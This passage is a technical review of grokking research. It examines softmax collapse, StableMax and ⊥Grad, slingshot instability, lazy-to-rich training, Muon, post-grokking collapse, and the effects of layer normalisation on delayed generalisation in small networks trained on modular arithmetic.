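Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. They trained MLPs with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay, and recorded the share of training examples affected. When the networks trained on 40% of the addition table, collapse set in before test accuracy had improved. With more data, the networks began to generalise but stopped improving when collapse set in, which happened sooner in float32 than in float64. In another test, the group removed the correct answers' gradients from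 epoch 6,000 onwards while a network was generalising, and its progress stopped. This does not reproduce collapse exactly, because they removed the gradients by multiplying the correct logits by zero, which also changes the wrong answers' probabilities.

Higher precision only delays the failure. Float64 keeps 53 binary digits, which raises the threshold from 16.6 to 36.7, so the failure occurs once the logits are a little over twice as large. With 40% of the table, even float64 did not lead to generalisation.

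### StableMax and ⊥Grad

The group's first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that changes much more slowly:

$$s(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & x\ge0\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & x<0\end{cases}\qquad p_c=\frac{s(z_c)}{\sum_k s(z_k)}.$$

For two answers with logits $z$ and $-z$, an ordinary softmax in float32 loses the smaller term once $z$ exceeds about 8.3. StableMax does not lose it until $z$ reaches about 4,100. With StableMax, the MLPs that had failed with 40% of the addition table grokked without weight decay, as did MLPs trained on sparse parity and on 200 handwritten digits. Their weight norms rose substantially as they generalised, which adds to the evidence that the norm does not have to fall. On modular addition, the output weights also concentrated on a few Fourier frequencies, so that structure does not require weight decay either.

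StableMax prevents rounding errors, but it also changes the loss. As the gap between the correct answer's output and the others grows, the gradients shrink exponentially under softmax but much more slowly under StableMax. The success of StableMax therefore shows that the ordinary loss was preventing these networks from generalising, but not that rounding alone was responsible. The precision comparison isolates the effect of rounding better.

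The second remedy, ⊥Grad (pronounced "ortho-grad"), removes the part of the gradient $g$ that points along the weight vector $\theta$:

$$g_\perp=g-\frac{\theta^\top g}{\theta^\top\theta}\,\theta.$$

A small gradient-descent step along $-g_\perp$ lowers the loss unless $g_\perp$ is zero, but barely changes the weight norm. A transformer trained this way without weight decay reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps. An MLP trained the same way on addition fitted its training and test examples at almost the same time, and generalised sooner than networks trained with the best weight decay strength tested.

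This is stronger evidence that growth causes the delay, since ⊥Grad leaves the loss unchanged. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the logits, because stopping the weights from growing also keeps the effective learning rate up, an effect Prieto and colleagues leave for later work. The remedies also don't reliably help on larger tasks. GPT-2 Small, a language model, had the correct next token among its top five guesses 60.5% of the time with softmax, 59.6% with ⊥Grad and 51.9% with StableMax.

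### The slingshot effect

Networks sometimes grok without weight decay even with an ordinary softmax. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) found that such grokking almost always coincided with bursts of instability. Their main example was a two-layer transformer learning modular division with Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based. It fitted its training set by around step 300, but its validation accuracy began to rise only after 100,000 steps.

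In between, the network went through repeated cycles. In each one, the norm of its last layer first grew quickly while its internal features hardly changed. Then the training loss spiked, the network misclassified some training examples, and the norm levelled off. The features changed rapidly at this point, and validation accuracy often jumped. The same cycles appeared in image classifiers and in networks without nonlinearities. They occurred only with optimisers that divide each gradient by a running estimate of its size, such as Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, and not with plain gradient descent.

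Adam adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to that estimate to avoid dividing by zero. Smaller values of $\epsilon$ gave more cycles and earlier grokking. At the largest value tested, $10^{-5}$, there were no cycles, and the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps. Thilak and colleagues suggest that a small $\epsilon$ makes training unstable where the loss is sharply curved. For a simplified optimiser and a quadratic loss, they show that training always converges if the largest curvature is below $2\epsilon/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At their learning rate of 0.001, that limit is 0.00002 for $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ and 0.02 for $\epsilon=10^{-5}$.

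The comparison does not show that the spikes themselves cause grokking, because a large $\epsilon$ also weakens ordinary learning. If a gradient and its running estimate are both $10^{-8}$, Adam's step is half its usual size with $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ and about a thousandth of that usual size with $\epsilon=10^{-5}$. Prieto and colleagues found that too large an $\epsilon$ could stop learning even before softmax collapse.

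Thilak and colleagues also trained networks stably, without the spikes, and reached similar generalisation much sooner by using weight decay or by rescaling the last layer's weights and inputs to length one. Both methods apparently work by limiting growth. The group did not establish what causes the cycles.

Later work traces the spikes to rounding. Nanda and colleagues had already seen them disappear in some float64 runs. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, report the same and identify a feedback loop between the average row of the unembedding and the average internal vector. A simplified calculation shows how such a loop can arise. Let $g_c$ be the gradient for answer $c$'s logit, $u_c$ the corresponding unembedding row and $h$ the last internal vector. A gradient-descent step on one example then gives

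$$\Delta\bar u=-\frac{\eta}{p}\Big(\sum_c g_c\Big)h,\qquad \Delta h\propto-\sum_c g_c u_c,$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of the $p$ rows. In exact arithmetic the gradients sum to zero and $\bar u$ does not move. After softmax collapse the sum is positive, so each step pushes $\bar u$ away from $h$. The same error pushes $h$ away from $\bar u$, and each grows in the direction opposite to the other. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the exact loss gives no gradient to reverse this growth. Adam makes it faster by magnifying very small gradients.

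Rounding can therefore both stop grokking and restart it. Prieto and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that slingshots bring networks out of complete softmax collapse. This would explain why runs without weight decay seemed to need slingshots. Truong's clamped networks may be a related case, since at a high norm they generalised sooner in ordinary precision than in higher precision. Networks also grok with plain gradient descent, so slingshots are not a general cause of grokking.

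### Lazy and rich training

An experimenter can also set the output scale directly, by multiplying the network's output by a constant $\alpha$. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, use this multiplier to control how soon a network changes its internal features. If $\alpha$ is large, tiny changes in the weights produce large changes in the output. The network can then fit its training data while its weights $w$ stay so close to their initial values $w_0$ that

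$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

In lazy training, the network behaves like a linear model whose features were fixed at random before training began. If those features suit the task badly, the network fits the training examples but does poorly on new ones. Later it starts to learn new features, which is called rich training, and test performance improves. Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking is this transition from lazy to rich training. Grokking also requires enough data for the network to generalise eventually, but not so much that training and test loss fall together.

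Their main test was a regression task in which the target depends on the square of one hidden combination of $D$ inputs. A network that keeps its initial features needs on the order of $D^2$ examples to learn such a target, while one that learns features needs far fewer, so only rich training generalises over a range of training-set sizes. Within that range, raising $\alpha$ lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay. These networks used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and their weight norms rose as they grokked. A two-layer MLP trained on modular arithmetic with mean squared error did the same.

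On this account, large initial weights delay generalisation because they make training lazy, and the weight norm has no special role. Other changes that make training lazy should then cause the same delay, and Kumar and colleagues found that they did. *Position* (2025) derives a similar rule from a simple layered model, in which the delay depends on the size of the initial weights relative to the targets. Enlarging the targets should therefore remove the delay, as should shrinking the inputs, the initial weights or the output. Weight decay can still affect the timing. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) cites earlier findings that the transition is usually much later and less sharp without it.

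Prieto and colleagues found that changing $\alpha$ lengthened or shortened the delay in networks that generalised anyway, but that no value of $\alpha$ made their networks grok with cross-entropy and no regularisation. They attribute this failure to softmax collapse. Their deeper networks also failed with mean squared error, which does not keep falling as the logits grow, so collapse cannot be the whole explanation.

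### The multiplier under AdamW

Singh and colleagues object that changing $\alpha$ can change the optimisation as well as the laziness of training. Let $h=\alpha f$ be the scaled output. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta}=\alpha\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}.$$

For mean squared error, $\partial\mathcal L/\partial h=\alpha f-y$. When $\alpha f$ is large compared with the target $y$, this derivative contributes a second factor of $\alpha$, so the gradient grows as $\alpha^2$. Under plain gradient descent, a learning rate of $\eta_0/\alpha^2$ keeps the weight updates comparable. Singh and colleagues say that Kumar's group followed this rule.

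For cross-entropy, $\partial\mathcal L/\partial h$ is a probability minus 0 or 1. It always lies between −1 and 1, so the gradient grows only roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. AdamW then removes even that factor. If $m$ and $v$ are its running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient for the unscaled network, the update (apart from weight decay) is approximately

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\eta\,\frac{\alpha m}{\sqrt{\alpha^2v}}=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v}.$$

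The approximation is best early in training, before $\alpha$ has much effect on the probabilities. Since the update no longer depends on $\alpha$, the rule $\eta=\eta_0/\alpha^2$ creates the kind of difference it was meant to remove. The rule also changes weight decay, because AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step. With $\eta_0=0.001$, $\lambda=1$ and $\alpha=10$, the updates become 100 times smaller, and decay alone takes about 69,000 steps to halve the weights instead of 690. That would delay grokking whether or not the network trained lazily.

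Singh and colleagues tested this on the standard one-layer transformer. When they set the learning rate to $\eta_0/\alpha^2$, larger multipliers delayed generalisation, as the lazy-to-rich account predicts. But when they fixed the learning rate at 0.001, larger multipliers made generalisation happen earlier. The network's features also changed continuously during training, which is hard to reconcile with a long lazy phase.

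The reversal shows that the original trend depended on the learning-rate rule, but fixing the rate doesn't isolate the effect of laziness either. Under AdamW, a weight update of a given size changes the output in proportion to $\alpha$, so the outputs of networks with larger multipliers also change faster. A rate of $\eta_0/\alpha$, with $\lambda$ multiplied by $\alpha$ to keep the decay per step constant, would control for this better. Larger multipliers also make it easier to cross the test-loss threshold that Singh and colleagues use to date generalisation. Because the weight norm was free to change, a network with a larger multiplier could produce the same logits with smaller weights.

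The objection does not apply to plain gradient descent with mean squared error, where the learning-rate rule does keep the updates comparable. Kumar and colleagues' results in that setting, without weight decay, are still good evidence that a lazy start can cause grokking. The evidence that it does so in the standard transformer is much weaker.

### Faster grokking with Muon

Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices, changes how weights grow. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, $B=U\Sigma V^\top$, where the singular values in $\Sigma$ are the average's strengths in different directions. Muon then orthogonalises this average by replacing every positive singular value with 1, which gives the update $UV^\top$. This strengthens weak directions and makes the length of the update nearly independent of the size of the gradient. In practice, Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with usually five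 rounds of matrix multiplication. AdamW still trains the embedding and unembedding.

Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (*Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, 2025) reported a mean grokking time of 103 epochs with Muon and 153 with AdamW across their tasks. Wang (*The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, 2026) separated orthogonalisation from a scaling factor that depends on the shape of each matrix. He trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, with five seeds per variant. "Stable" below means the step after which accuracy stayed at or above 95% for the rest of the run.

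| Optimiser | First reached 95% | Stable | Largest singular value at grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 | 5.5 |
| Orthogonalisation only | 1,744 | 1,744 | 6.2 |
| Scaling factor only | 3,088 | 4,932 | 11.0 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 | 15.9 |

Orthogonalisation accounts for the speed-up. It balances the update across directions and also keeps the step length constant as the gradients shrink, and the test doesn't show whether one of these effects helped the networks or both did.

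The largest singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. It was about three times as large with AdamW as with full Muon, so there is no single value at which networks grok. Wang describes the Muon networks as having found a different solution, because their embeddings were spread across many Fourier frequencies instead of a few. Whether the smaller values made grokking faster is unknown, since the optimiser changed both.

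The advantage in stability is less certain. In a separate sweep with four seeds, full Muon at the same learning rate again took an average of 1,856 steps to first reach 95% accuracy, but 4,744 to become stable. With one round of orthogonalisation instead of five, networks reached 95% sooner, but six of eight later collapsed, some to 23%. Full Muon was also slower than AdamW on modular subtraction.

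Updates of constant length can keep changing a network while its loss stays nearly constant. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, using weight decay and a Muon-like update of fixed length. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, all 20 networks classified every training example correctly, and their training loss stayed well above zero and varied by less than 8%. Test accuracy rose from zero to over 90% in the same period. A new readout, fitted to the hidden features using only training examples, exceeded 90% test accuracy over 3,000 steps before the network itself did. The features therefore improved before the network's outputs did, and the late improvement did not depend on the training loss approaching zero.

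### Collapse after grokking

Constant step lengths can become a problem when the loss approaches zero. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) trained one-layer transformers without normalisation on addition modulo 113. Their chosen Muon setting grokked after a median of 5,400 steps, compared with 8,300 for an AdamW setting they had picked for stability. All nine Muon settings in their sweep later lost test accuracy, but so did four of the seven AdamW settings that grokked, so the problem is not specific to Muon.

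The group examined one collapse in each of five runs. By then, the average internal vector had grown to a length of between 10,374 and 12,203. If $\mu$ is this average, $h$ the vector for a particular input and $\Delta W_U$ the latest change to the unembedding, the logits change by

$$\Delta z=\Delta W_U(h-\mu)+\Delta W_U\,\mu.$$

The second term is the same for every input. With $\mu$ of length 11,000, changing one unembedding row by 0.001 in the direction of $\mu$ moves that answer's logit by 11 on every input. In one run, a single update cut test accuracy from 100% to 0.93%. Applying only the second term had the same effect, while applying only the first left accuracy at 100%. New readouts fitted to the collapsed networks' features, again using only training examples, reached at least 98.2% test accuracy, so the features still contained most of what the networks had learned.

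Rounding errors in the cross-entropy contributed to these failures. When Janati and colleagues switched to a more accurate calculation at step 6,000, all five runs avoided collapse through step 100,000. When they instead cut Muon's learning rate tenfold, all five collapsed. In a shorter test, just forcing the gradients to sum to zero across the answers also prevented collapse, although the gradients still contained large errors. This supports the feedback loop described in *Grokking or Glitching?*. Correcting the gradients only at the final, damaging update was too late to prevent collapse.

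More accurate arithmetic did not prevent collapse in networks with RMS normalisation. The group trained four new networks with accurate cross-entropy from the start and RMS layers without learned gains, so the vectors reaching the unembedding could not grow. All four grokked and then collapsed between steps 14,271 and 15,789. This time the damage came from updates to the embeddings, and restoring the previous embeddings brought test accuracy back to at least 98.4%.

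## What layer normalisation changes

The clamp experiments mostly used networks without normalisation layers, in which larger weights give larger logits. Normalisation weakens that link by an amount that depends on where the layers are placed and whether their learned gains can change.

In the usual arrangement, called pre-norm, each sublayer (attention or the MLP) reads a normalised copy of the residual stream $h$ and adds its output to the stream itself:

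$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h)).$$

The equation does not limit the length of $h$. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes this length as nearly free in the forward pass, because each block's computation depends far more on the direction of $h$. The length still affects learning. Without its gain, RMSNorm is $\sqrt n\,h/\lVert h\rVert$, so a small change $\delta$ at right angles to $h$ changes the result by $\sqrt n\,\delta/\lVert h\rVert$. If the stream doubles in length, the sublayer becomes half as sensitive to what earlier layers add, and the gradients passing back through it also halve.

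The length also matters at the unembedding, unless a final normalisation layer comes first. With such a layer, and with all its gains equal to $g$, the earlier formula for the logits becomes

$$z_c = \tau\,\lVert u_c\rVert\,g\sqrt n\,\cos\phi_c.$$

With layer normalisation, increasing the norm of the residual stream no longer makes the network more confident, but increasing the gain or the norm of the unembedding rows still does. Weight decay does not always limit the gain. Truong and colleagues, for example, applied it only to weight matrices.

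### Growth of scale-invariant weights

Without weight decay, scale-invariant weights grow with every gradient step, because the gradient is perpendicular to them. Suppose they start at norm 1 and receive 300 updates of length 0.1, each perpendicular to the current weights. Every update adds 0.01 to the squared norm, which rises from 1 to 4, so the norm doubles. An update of the same length then turns the weights only half as far. Under plain gradient descent, the gradients shrink as the norm grows, so doubling the norm takes about 750 steps.

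Weight decay halts this growth where the two effects balance. For updates of length $u$, each step adds $u^2$ to the squared norm and removes a fraction of about $2\eta\lambda$, so the norm $r$ settles where

$$r^2\approx\frac{u^2}{2\eta\lambda},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{u}{r}\approx\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

With $u=0.1$, $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=1$, the norm settles at about 2.2 and each update turns the weights by 2.6 degrees, an angle that does not depend on $u$. For these weights, decay controls how fast the direction changes, and the norm at which they settle does not show how efficient the solution is. With AdamW the calculation is only approximate, because the optimiser rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so the update may not be perpendicular to the weights.

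Few matrices in a transformer are scale-invariant on their own. In a pre-norm network with a final normalisation layer, the function stays the same if everything that writes to the residual stream (the embeddings, the position vectors, and the output matrices and biases of attention and the MLP) is multiplied by the same factor. Enlarging just one of these changes the direction of their sum. If the stream is $(3,0)$ and the MLP adds $(0,4)$, the sum points 53 degrees from the first axis. Doubling the MLP's output matrix changes the sum to $(3,8)$, which points 69 degrees from that axis. The scale of the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention each position receives, also matters because larger ones focus attention more sharply.

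### Growth of the residual stream across layers

How fast the residual stream grows with depth depends on the direction of each new contribution relative to the stream. If the initial stream and 48 contributions all have length 1 and point the same way, their sum has length 49. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes such roughly linear growth early in training, when layer outputs still point approximately along the original embedding. If the contributions are independent, their squared lengths add, so the sum has length about 7. Using the same calculation, *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that a layer after $L$ others must write a vector of length about $\sqrt L$ to have much effect.

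The residual stream grows exponentially with depth if each layer adds a vector whose size is proportional to the stream's current size. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) derives this for networks without normalisation, assuming the layers' contributions are weakly correlated. In these networks, larger inputs to a sublayer give larger outputs. Normalisation keeps the inputs the same size, so exponential growth is no longer automatic.

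*Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the norm of the residual stream in GPT2-XL, a language model with 48 layers, grows by an average of about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to roughly eightfold. Independent layer contributions of equal length would give a similar total, but the stream would already be five times as long by the halfway point, compared with 2.9 times under steady growth of 4.5%. If a layer's contribution is perpendicular to the stream, it must be about 30% as long as the stream to produce 4.5% growth.

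Since the sublayers read vectors of standard length, later layers must produce these longer outputs through larger weights or gains. The GPT2-XL analysis found some weights that increase exponentially with layer number. *Learning in Compact Spaces* suggests the gains as a likely source of the longer outputs in its models, because regularisation restrains the weights. The favoured explanation in the GPT2-XL analysis is that layers cannot easily cancel features already in the stream but can overshadow them by writing slightly larger ones, after which the next normalisation layer shrinks the old features relative to the new.

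The residual stream's growth also varies with the model and the design. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, another pre-norm model, the layers' contributions relative to the stream drop sharply near the middle and recover only in the last few layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares several designs at 1.3 billion parameters. Its figures imply that the stream's final variance was about 3.5 times as high under ordinary pre-norm as under Layer-Norm Scaling, which divides the normalised input of layer $l$ by $\sqrt l$. Under LayerRoPE, which the paper presents as an improvement, the variance was four times that of pre-norm, so high variance in the stream is not in itself a defect.

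Most grokking experiments use one-layer networks, where the residual stream receives only two additions and so has little chance to grow with depth. But its length can also differ between inputs. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* points out that normalisation removes these differences before a sublayer can use them. This could help generalisation if the network would otherwise use length to memorise its training examples.

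### LayerNorm at different positions

Singh and colleagues tested whether the placement of LayerNorm matters by adding it to selected inputs of the standard one-layer transformer. They trained each network for 10,000 epochs, with the same task, training fraction, learning rate and weight decay as Nanda and colleagues. Of attention's three inputs, queries and keys determine how much weight each position receives, and values supply the vectors that attention combines. The main comparisons average over five seeds.

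| Inputs with LayerNorm | Speed of generalisation |
|---|---|
| MLP | Fastest |
| MLP and all attention inputs | Second fastest of the four main arrangements |
| All attention inputs | Slightly faster than without LayerNorm |
| None | Baseline |
| Values only | Much faster than the baseline, but slower than MLP only |
| Queries and keys only | Not within 10,000 epochs |

The ranking did not match how quickly the networks fitted their training data. RMSNorm gave very similar results, so subtracting the mean is not essential to the effect. Three-layer transformers of width 64 also behaved much like the one-layer networks.

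Singh and colleagues date generalisation by test loss, so an arrangement that enlarges the logits could appear to generalise sooner than it does. They also applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings and divided the variance between frequencies by the variance within them. This ratio, which is calculated without the logits, rises as a few frequencies come to dominate. In the four main arrangements, it passed 1 in the same order as the networks generalised, so larger logits are unlikely to explain the whole ranking. All four eventually developed periodic embeddings, so LayerNorm mainly changed how soon the Fourier structure appeared.

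The slingshot effect is harder to exclude. The two fastest arrangements, which both normalise the MLP input, also went through slingshots, and earlier work found that test accuracy often jumps during these bursts of instability. They may therefore be faster partly because their training is less stable.

### How far the MLP relies on input length

Singh and colleagues argue that normalising the MLP input helps because it stops the MLP from using the length of its input vector as a shortcut to fit the training examples. To test this, they trained a network without LayerNorm and, at every step, computed its training loss a second time with $\mathrm{MLP}(y)$ replaced by $\mathrm{MLP}(y/\lVert y\rVert)$. They did not train the network on this second loss, which they call SR-train.

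SR-train was much higher than the ordinary training loss. It rose while the network memorised and fell as the network grokked. Singh and colleagues conclude that the memorising network depends heavily on the length of the MLP input, and that this dependence weakens when it generalises.

The test changes more than the differences in length between examples, however. The equations in the paper give the MLP no biases, and a ReLU network without biases satisfies

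$$\mathrm{MLP}\!\left(\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}\right)=\frac{\mathrm{MLP}(y)}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

If every input vector had length 5, the lengths would not differ between examples, but the test would still divide the MLP's output by five. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 10 higher than each of the other 112, and that this lead comes entirely from the MLP's output. The test would reduce the lead to 2 and raise the loss from 0.005 to 2.8. SR-train could also fall during grokking just because weight decay brings the average length of the MLP input closer to 1. Rescaling each vector to the average length, instead of to 1, would remove the differences between examples without changing the average length.

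The runs with LayerNorm on the values alone provide better evidence. The output of attention is proportional to its value inputs, so their length affects the length of the MLP input. Normalising the values should remove some of the variation in length that reaches the MLP, but not the part that travels directly along the residual stream. As the shortcut explanation predicts, normalising the values sped up generalisation, but less than normalising the MLP input did. In the networks with normalised values, SR-train no longer rose during memorisation.

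The speed-up may instead come from LayerNorm making the MLP's inputs larger. At a width of 128 and with its initial gains, LayerNorm gives the MLP a vector of length about 11.3. A longer input produces a larger output from the same weights and larger gradients for the MLP's first matrix. Multiplying the MLP input by a suitable constant, without normalising it, would show how much of the speed-up comes from this change in average size.

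### Attention entropy

Longer inputs have a different effect on queries and keys. Each attention score is a product of a query and a key, so multiplying the inputs to both by some factor multiplies the scores by its square. A softmax then turns the scores into weights $p_j$ that add up to 1. Their entropy,

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j,$$

is high when attention spreads over several positions and zero when it goes to one.

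Suppose the embeddings have length 2, the scores of $a$ and $b$ differ by 0.1, and the equals sign gets no attention weight. The two numbers then get weights of 52% and 48%, with an entropy of 0.69. LayerNorm lengthens the vectors to 11.3, which makes the scores 32 times as large. The difference becomes 3.2, the weights become 96% and 4%, and the entropy falls to about 0.17. The Fourier solution has to combine information from both numbers, so it is hard to learn when one of them gets almost no attention.

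Measurements by Singh and colleagues fit this explanation. With LayerNorm on queries and keys only, attention entropy was lower and generalisation was slower than in the network without LayerNorm. They argue that the network without LayerNorm can use the length of its embeddings to adjust how sharply attention focuses, and that normalising queries and keys prevents this.

But low entropy alone does not explain the results. The arrangement with LayerNorm on all attention inputs also normalises the queries and keys, yet it generalised slightly sooner than the baseline. The benefit of normalising the values apparently outweighed the harm. Smaller query and key matrices could also have softened attention in the failed networks. Weight decay alone would have made those matrices tiny by the end of the run, so if attention stayed sharp, gradients from the training loss must have kept it sharp. Dividing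 the attention scores by a constant while leaving LayerNorm in place would test whether low entropy is responsible. The runs ended at 10,000 epochs, so the failed networks might still have generalised later.

### Holding the weight norm fixed with normalisation layers

Lyle and colleagues found the same problem when they added normalisation to their experiments with a fixed weight norm. Without normalisation, periodically rescaling the weights to their initial norm had produced fast and consistent grokking. When they put normalisation layers before attention, before the MLP and after the MLP, and kept the rest of the procedure the same, the rescaled networks did not generalise at all. The layers were RMSNorm by default, which again suggests that subtracting the mean was not the cause.

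Lyle and colleagues attribute the failure to attention. The normalisation layers made the inputs to attention much larger than at the default initialisation, so the attention weights had low entropy and were hard to optimise. A network with a free weight norm can compensate by shrinking its query and key matrices, but here rescaling restored them to their initial size.

The group then applied weight decay to the gains of the normalisation layers, and the networks grokked with their weight norms still fixed. Queries and keys are both computed from the normalised vector, so halving the gain cuts the attention scores to a quarter. In the numerical example, that would reduce the difference between the two scores from 3.2 to 0.8 and change the attention weights from 96% and 4% to 69% and 31%.

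Lyle and colleagues say that the rescaled network cannot escape without this decay. That is too strong if the gains were already trainable, since rescaling acted on the matrices of the linear layers and would have left the gains free to shrink. But once the network has fitted its training data, the loss provides very little gradient to shrink them, whereas decay continues to reduce them at every step.

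The result shows that a fixed weight norm does not guarantee grokking in a network with normalisation layers, even at a high effective learning rate. It is weaker evidence that attention was the only problem, because decay on all the gains also shrinks the MLP's inputs and its normalised output, and therefore probably the logits. Applying decay only to the gains before attention would separate these effects.

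Some further evidence points to attention. In the group's networks with normalisation and periodic rescaling, grokking often coincided with a fall in the rank of the attention outputs, which means the outputs varied along fewer directions. The rank fell only when the attention inputs or the query and key matrices became smaller. With decay on the gains and a learning rate that rose and then gradually fell, networks quickly reached perfect test accuracy and kept it for a million steps.

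The failed query-and-key networks of Singh and colleagues do not fully fit this account. Their weight norms were free to change, which according to Lyle and colleagues should have allowed them to succeed. Lyle and colleagues trained for up to a million steps, a hundred times as long as Singh and colleagues, which may explain the conflict.

### Attention models with and without LayerNorm

Truong and colleagues found a delay law by clamping the weight norm of an MLP, but the law no longer held when they added LayerNorm to a transformer. They compared two versions of a one-layer attention model on modular addition, one without LayerNorm and one with it, including a final LayerNorm before the unembedding.

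With LayerNorm, the total weight norm at grokking varied by 15–17% across training fractions. The unembedding norm varied by only 3–5% across training fractions and by about 4% across a tenfold range of learning rates. Truong and colleagues explain that the layers before a normalisation can change size without affecting the function, while the unembedding comes after the final normalisation and still sets the size of the logits. As the residual-stream example showed, the function stays the same only when the matrices that write to the stream change size together.

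The unembedding norm at grokking also rose with the prime, in proportion to $p^{0.77}$. Much of that increase comes from the matrix getting larger. It has about one row per possible answer, so its norm would grow as $p^{0.5}$ even if every row kept the same length.

The unembedding norm had nearly the same value whenever a network grokked, but it had no special control over the timing. Holding it above that value delayed grokking by at most about a factor of two, and clamping a group of earlier weights had a comparable effect. A consistent magnitude at grokking is therefore not enough to show that the magnitude determines the timing.

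Without LayerNorm, the exponential delay returned. The group clamped the total weight norm at four levels, with 16 seeds at each, and all the networks generalised:

| Held norm | Relative to the norm at grokking in free training | Median grokking time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 31.4 | 0.85 | 718 |
| 36.9 | 1.00 | 6,608 |
| 42.4 | 1.15 | 73,966 |
| 44.3 | 1.20 | 99,920 |

From the first level to the third, the grokking time rises 103-fold, compared with ninefold for the MLP over the same relative range. The exponent fitted to three norm levels is 15.45, about twice the MLP's, so raising the norm by a tenth of its usual value makes grokking take nearly five times as long. At the highest norm, the delay was only 64% of what the exponential predicts, similar to the slower rise at high norms in the MLP. If training had stopped at 30,000 steps, all the networks at the third level would have appeared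 to fail to grok.

The doubled exponent is roughly what one would expect if the delay depended on output scale. The longest route through the attention model has six weight matrices, twice as many as in the MLP, so the same small percentage increase in all the weights raises that route's contribution to the logits by about twice as large a percentage as in the MLP. This is only suggestive, because shorter routes also contribute to the logits, the attention pattern changes with the weights, and the group did not clamp the norm while correcting the output scale in this model.

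The comparison between the two versions also doesn't completely isolate the effect of LayerNorm. The group reports clamping the total norm in the version without LayerNorm, but clamping one set of weights at a time in the version with it. Clamping part of the network may have less effect in any architecture, so a direct comparison would clamp the total norm in both versions.

Learned gains could also explain why clamping the unembedding has a weak effect. In a network with a final normalisation layer, the logits depend on the product of the unembedding and the gain. If an experimenter holds the unembedding 15% above its usual norm, training can restore the logits by lowering the gain by 13%. At a learning rate of 0.001, AdamW could make that change in well under 200 steps. Fixing the gains at 1 during the clamp would rule out this compensation.

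The remaining delay of up to twofold could come from the effective learning rate, since each update turns a longer weight vector less. That would fit with the effect being moderate and appearing in several groups of weights. The accounts of Lyle and colleagues and of Truong and colleagues may therefore agree better for networks with normalisation layers than for the MLP.

### Compression after grokking

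LayerNorm can also change how much of a network's internal reorganisation takes place before it generalises. Truong measured this in *At-Grok Is Not Converged* through the effective rank of the embedding matrix, a count of how many directions the embeddings use substantially. If $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's singular values and $q_i=\sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$ are their shares of the total, the effective rank is

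$$R=\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\Big).$$

A matrix with ten equal singular values and no other nonzero ones has an effective rank of 10. The effective rank falls as a network converges to the Fourier solution and its embeddings concentrate on a few frequencies.

The audit trained an MLP and two versions of a one-layer attention model on problems modulo 59. The two attention models differed only in LayerNorm, and no clamp restricted the weights. Truong then calculated the share of the total fall in effective rank that had already happened by the time of grokking:

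$$\frac{R_{\text{start}}-R_{\text{grok}}}{R_{\text{start}}-R_{\text{final}}}.$$

By the time of grokking, 87% of the total fall in embedding rank had happened in the attention model without LayerNorm, 66% in the MLP and 25% in the attention model with LayerNorm. If the rank fell from 50 to 10 overall, it would be about 15 at grokking in the attention model without LayerNorm and 40 in the one with it. A network with LayerNorm could therefore answer unseen examples correctly before most of the compression of its embeddings had happened.

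After grokking, the total weight norm of the LayerNorm model grew while its embeddings compressed, so a larger norm went with a lower effective rank (rank correlation −0.80). Without LayerNorm, the correlation was +0.70. A shrinking weight norm is a poor marker of simplification in the LayerNorm model because its weights can grow with much less effect on the function it computes.

The direction of the LayerNorm effect is more certain than its size. This comparison used few seeds and stopped at 60,000 steps, and Truong warns that the exact figures are uncertain. He also found that the final rank can be misleading, because in MLPs with weak weight decay the rank levelled off after grokking and then collapsed again as the weight norm roughly doubled.

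### Testing scale invariance as the cause

A plausible explanation for the late compression is that LayerNorm makes a network insensitive to the size of its embeddings. Weight decay multiplies all the singular values of a matrix by the same factor, so it cannot lower the effective rank by itself. In a network without normalisation, the gradient restores the directions the network uses while the others fade, as in the earlier three-weight example. If the weights are scale-invariant, uniform shrinkage does not change the loss, so the gradient does not counteract it.

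Truong tested the scale invariance explanation with another version of the attention model, which applied RMS normalisation, without a learned gain, only to the embeddings. Before running it, he decided to accept the explanation only if less than 40% of the compression came before grokking and the correlation between weight norm and effective rank after grokking was below −0.30. The correlation was −0.56, which met the second condition, but 90% of the compression came before grokking, almost the same as the 88% in the model without normalisation. He therefore rejected the explanation.

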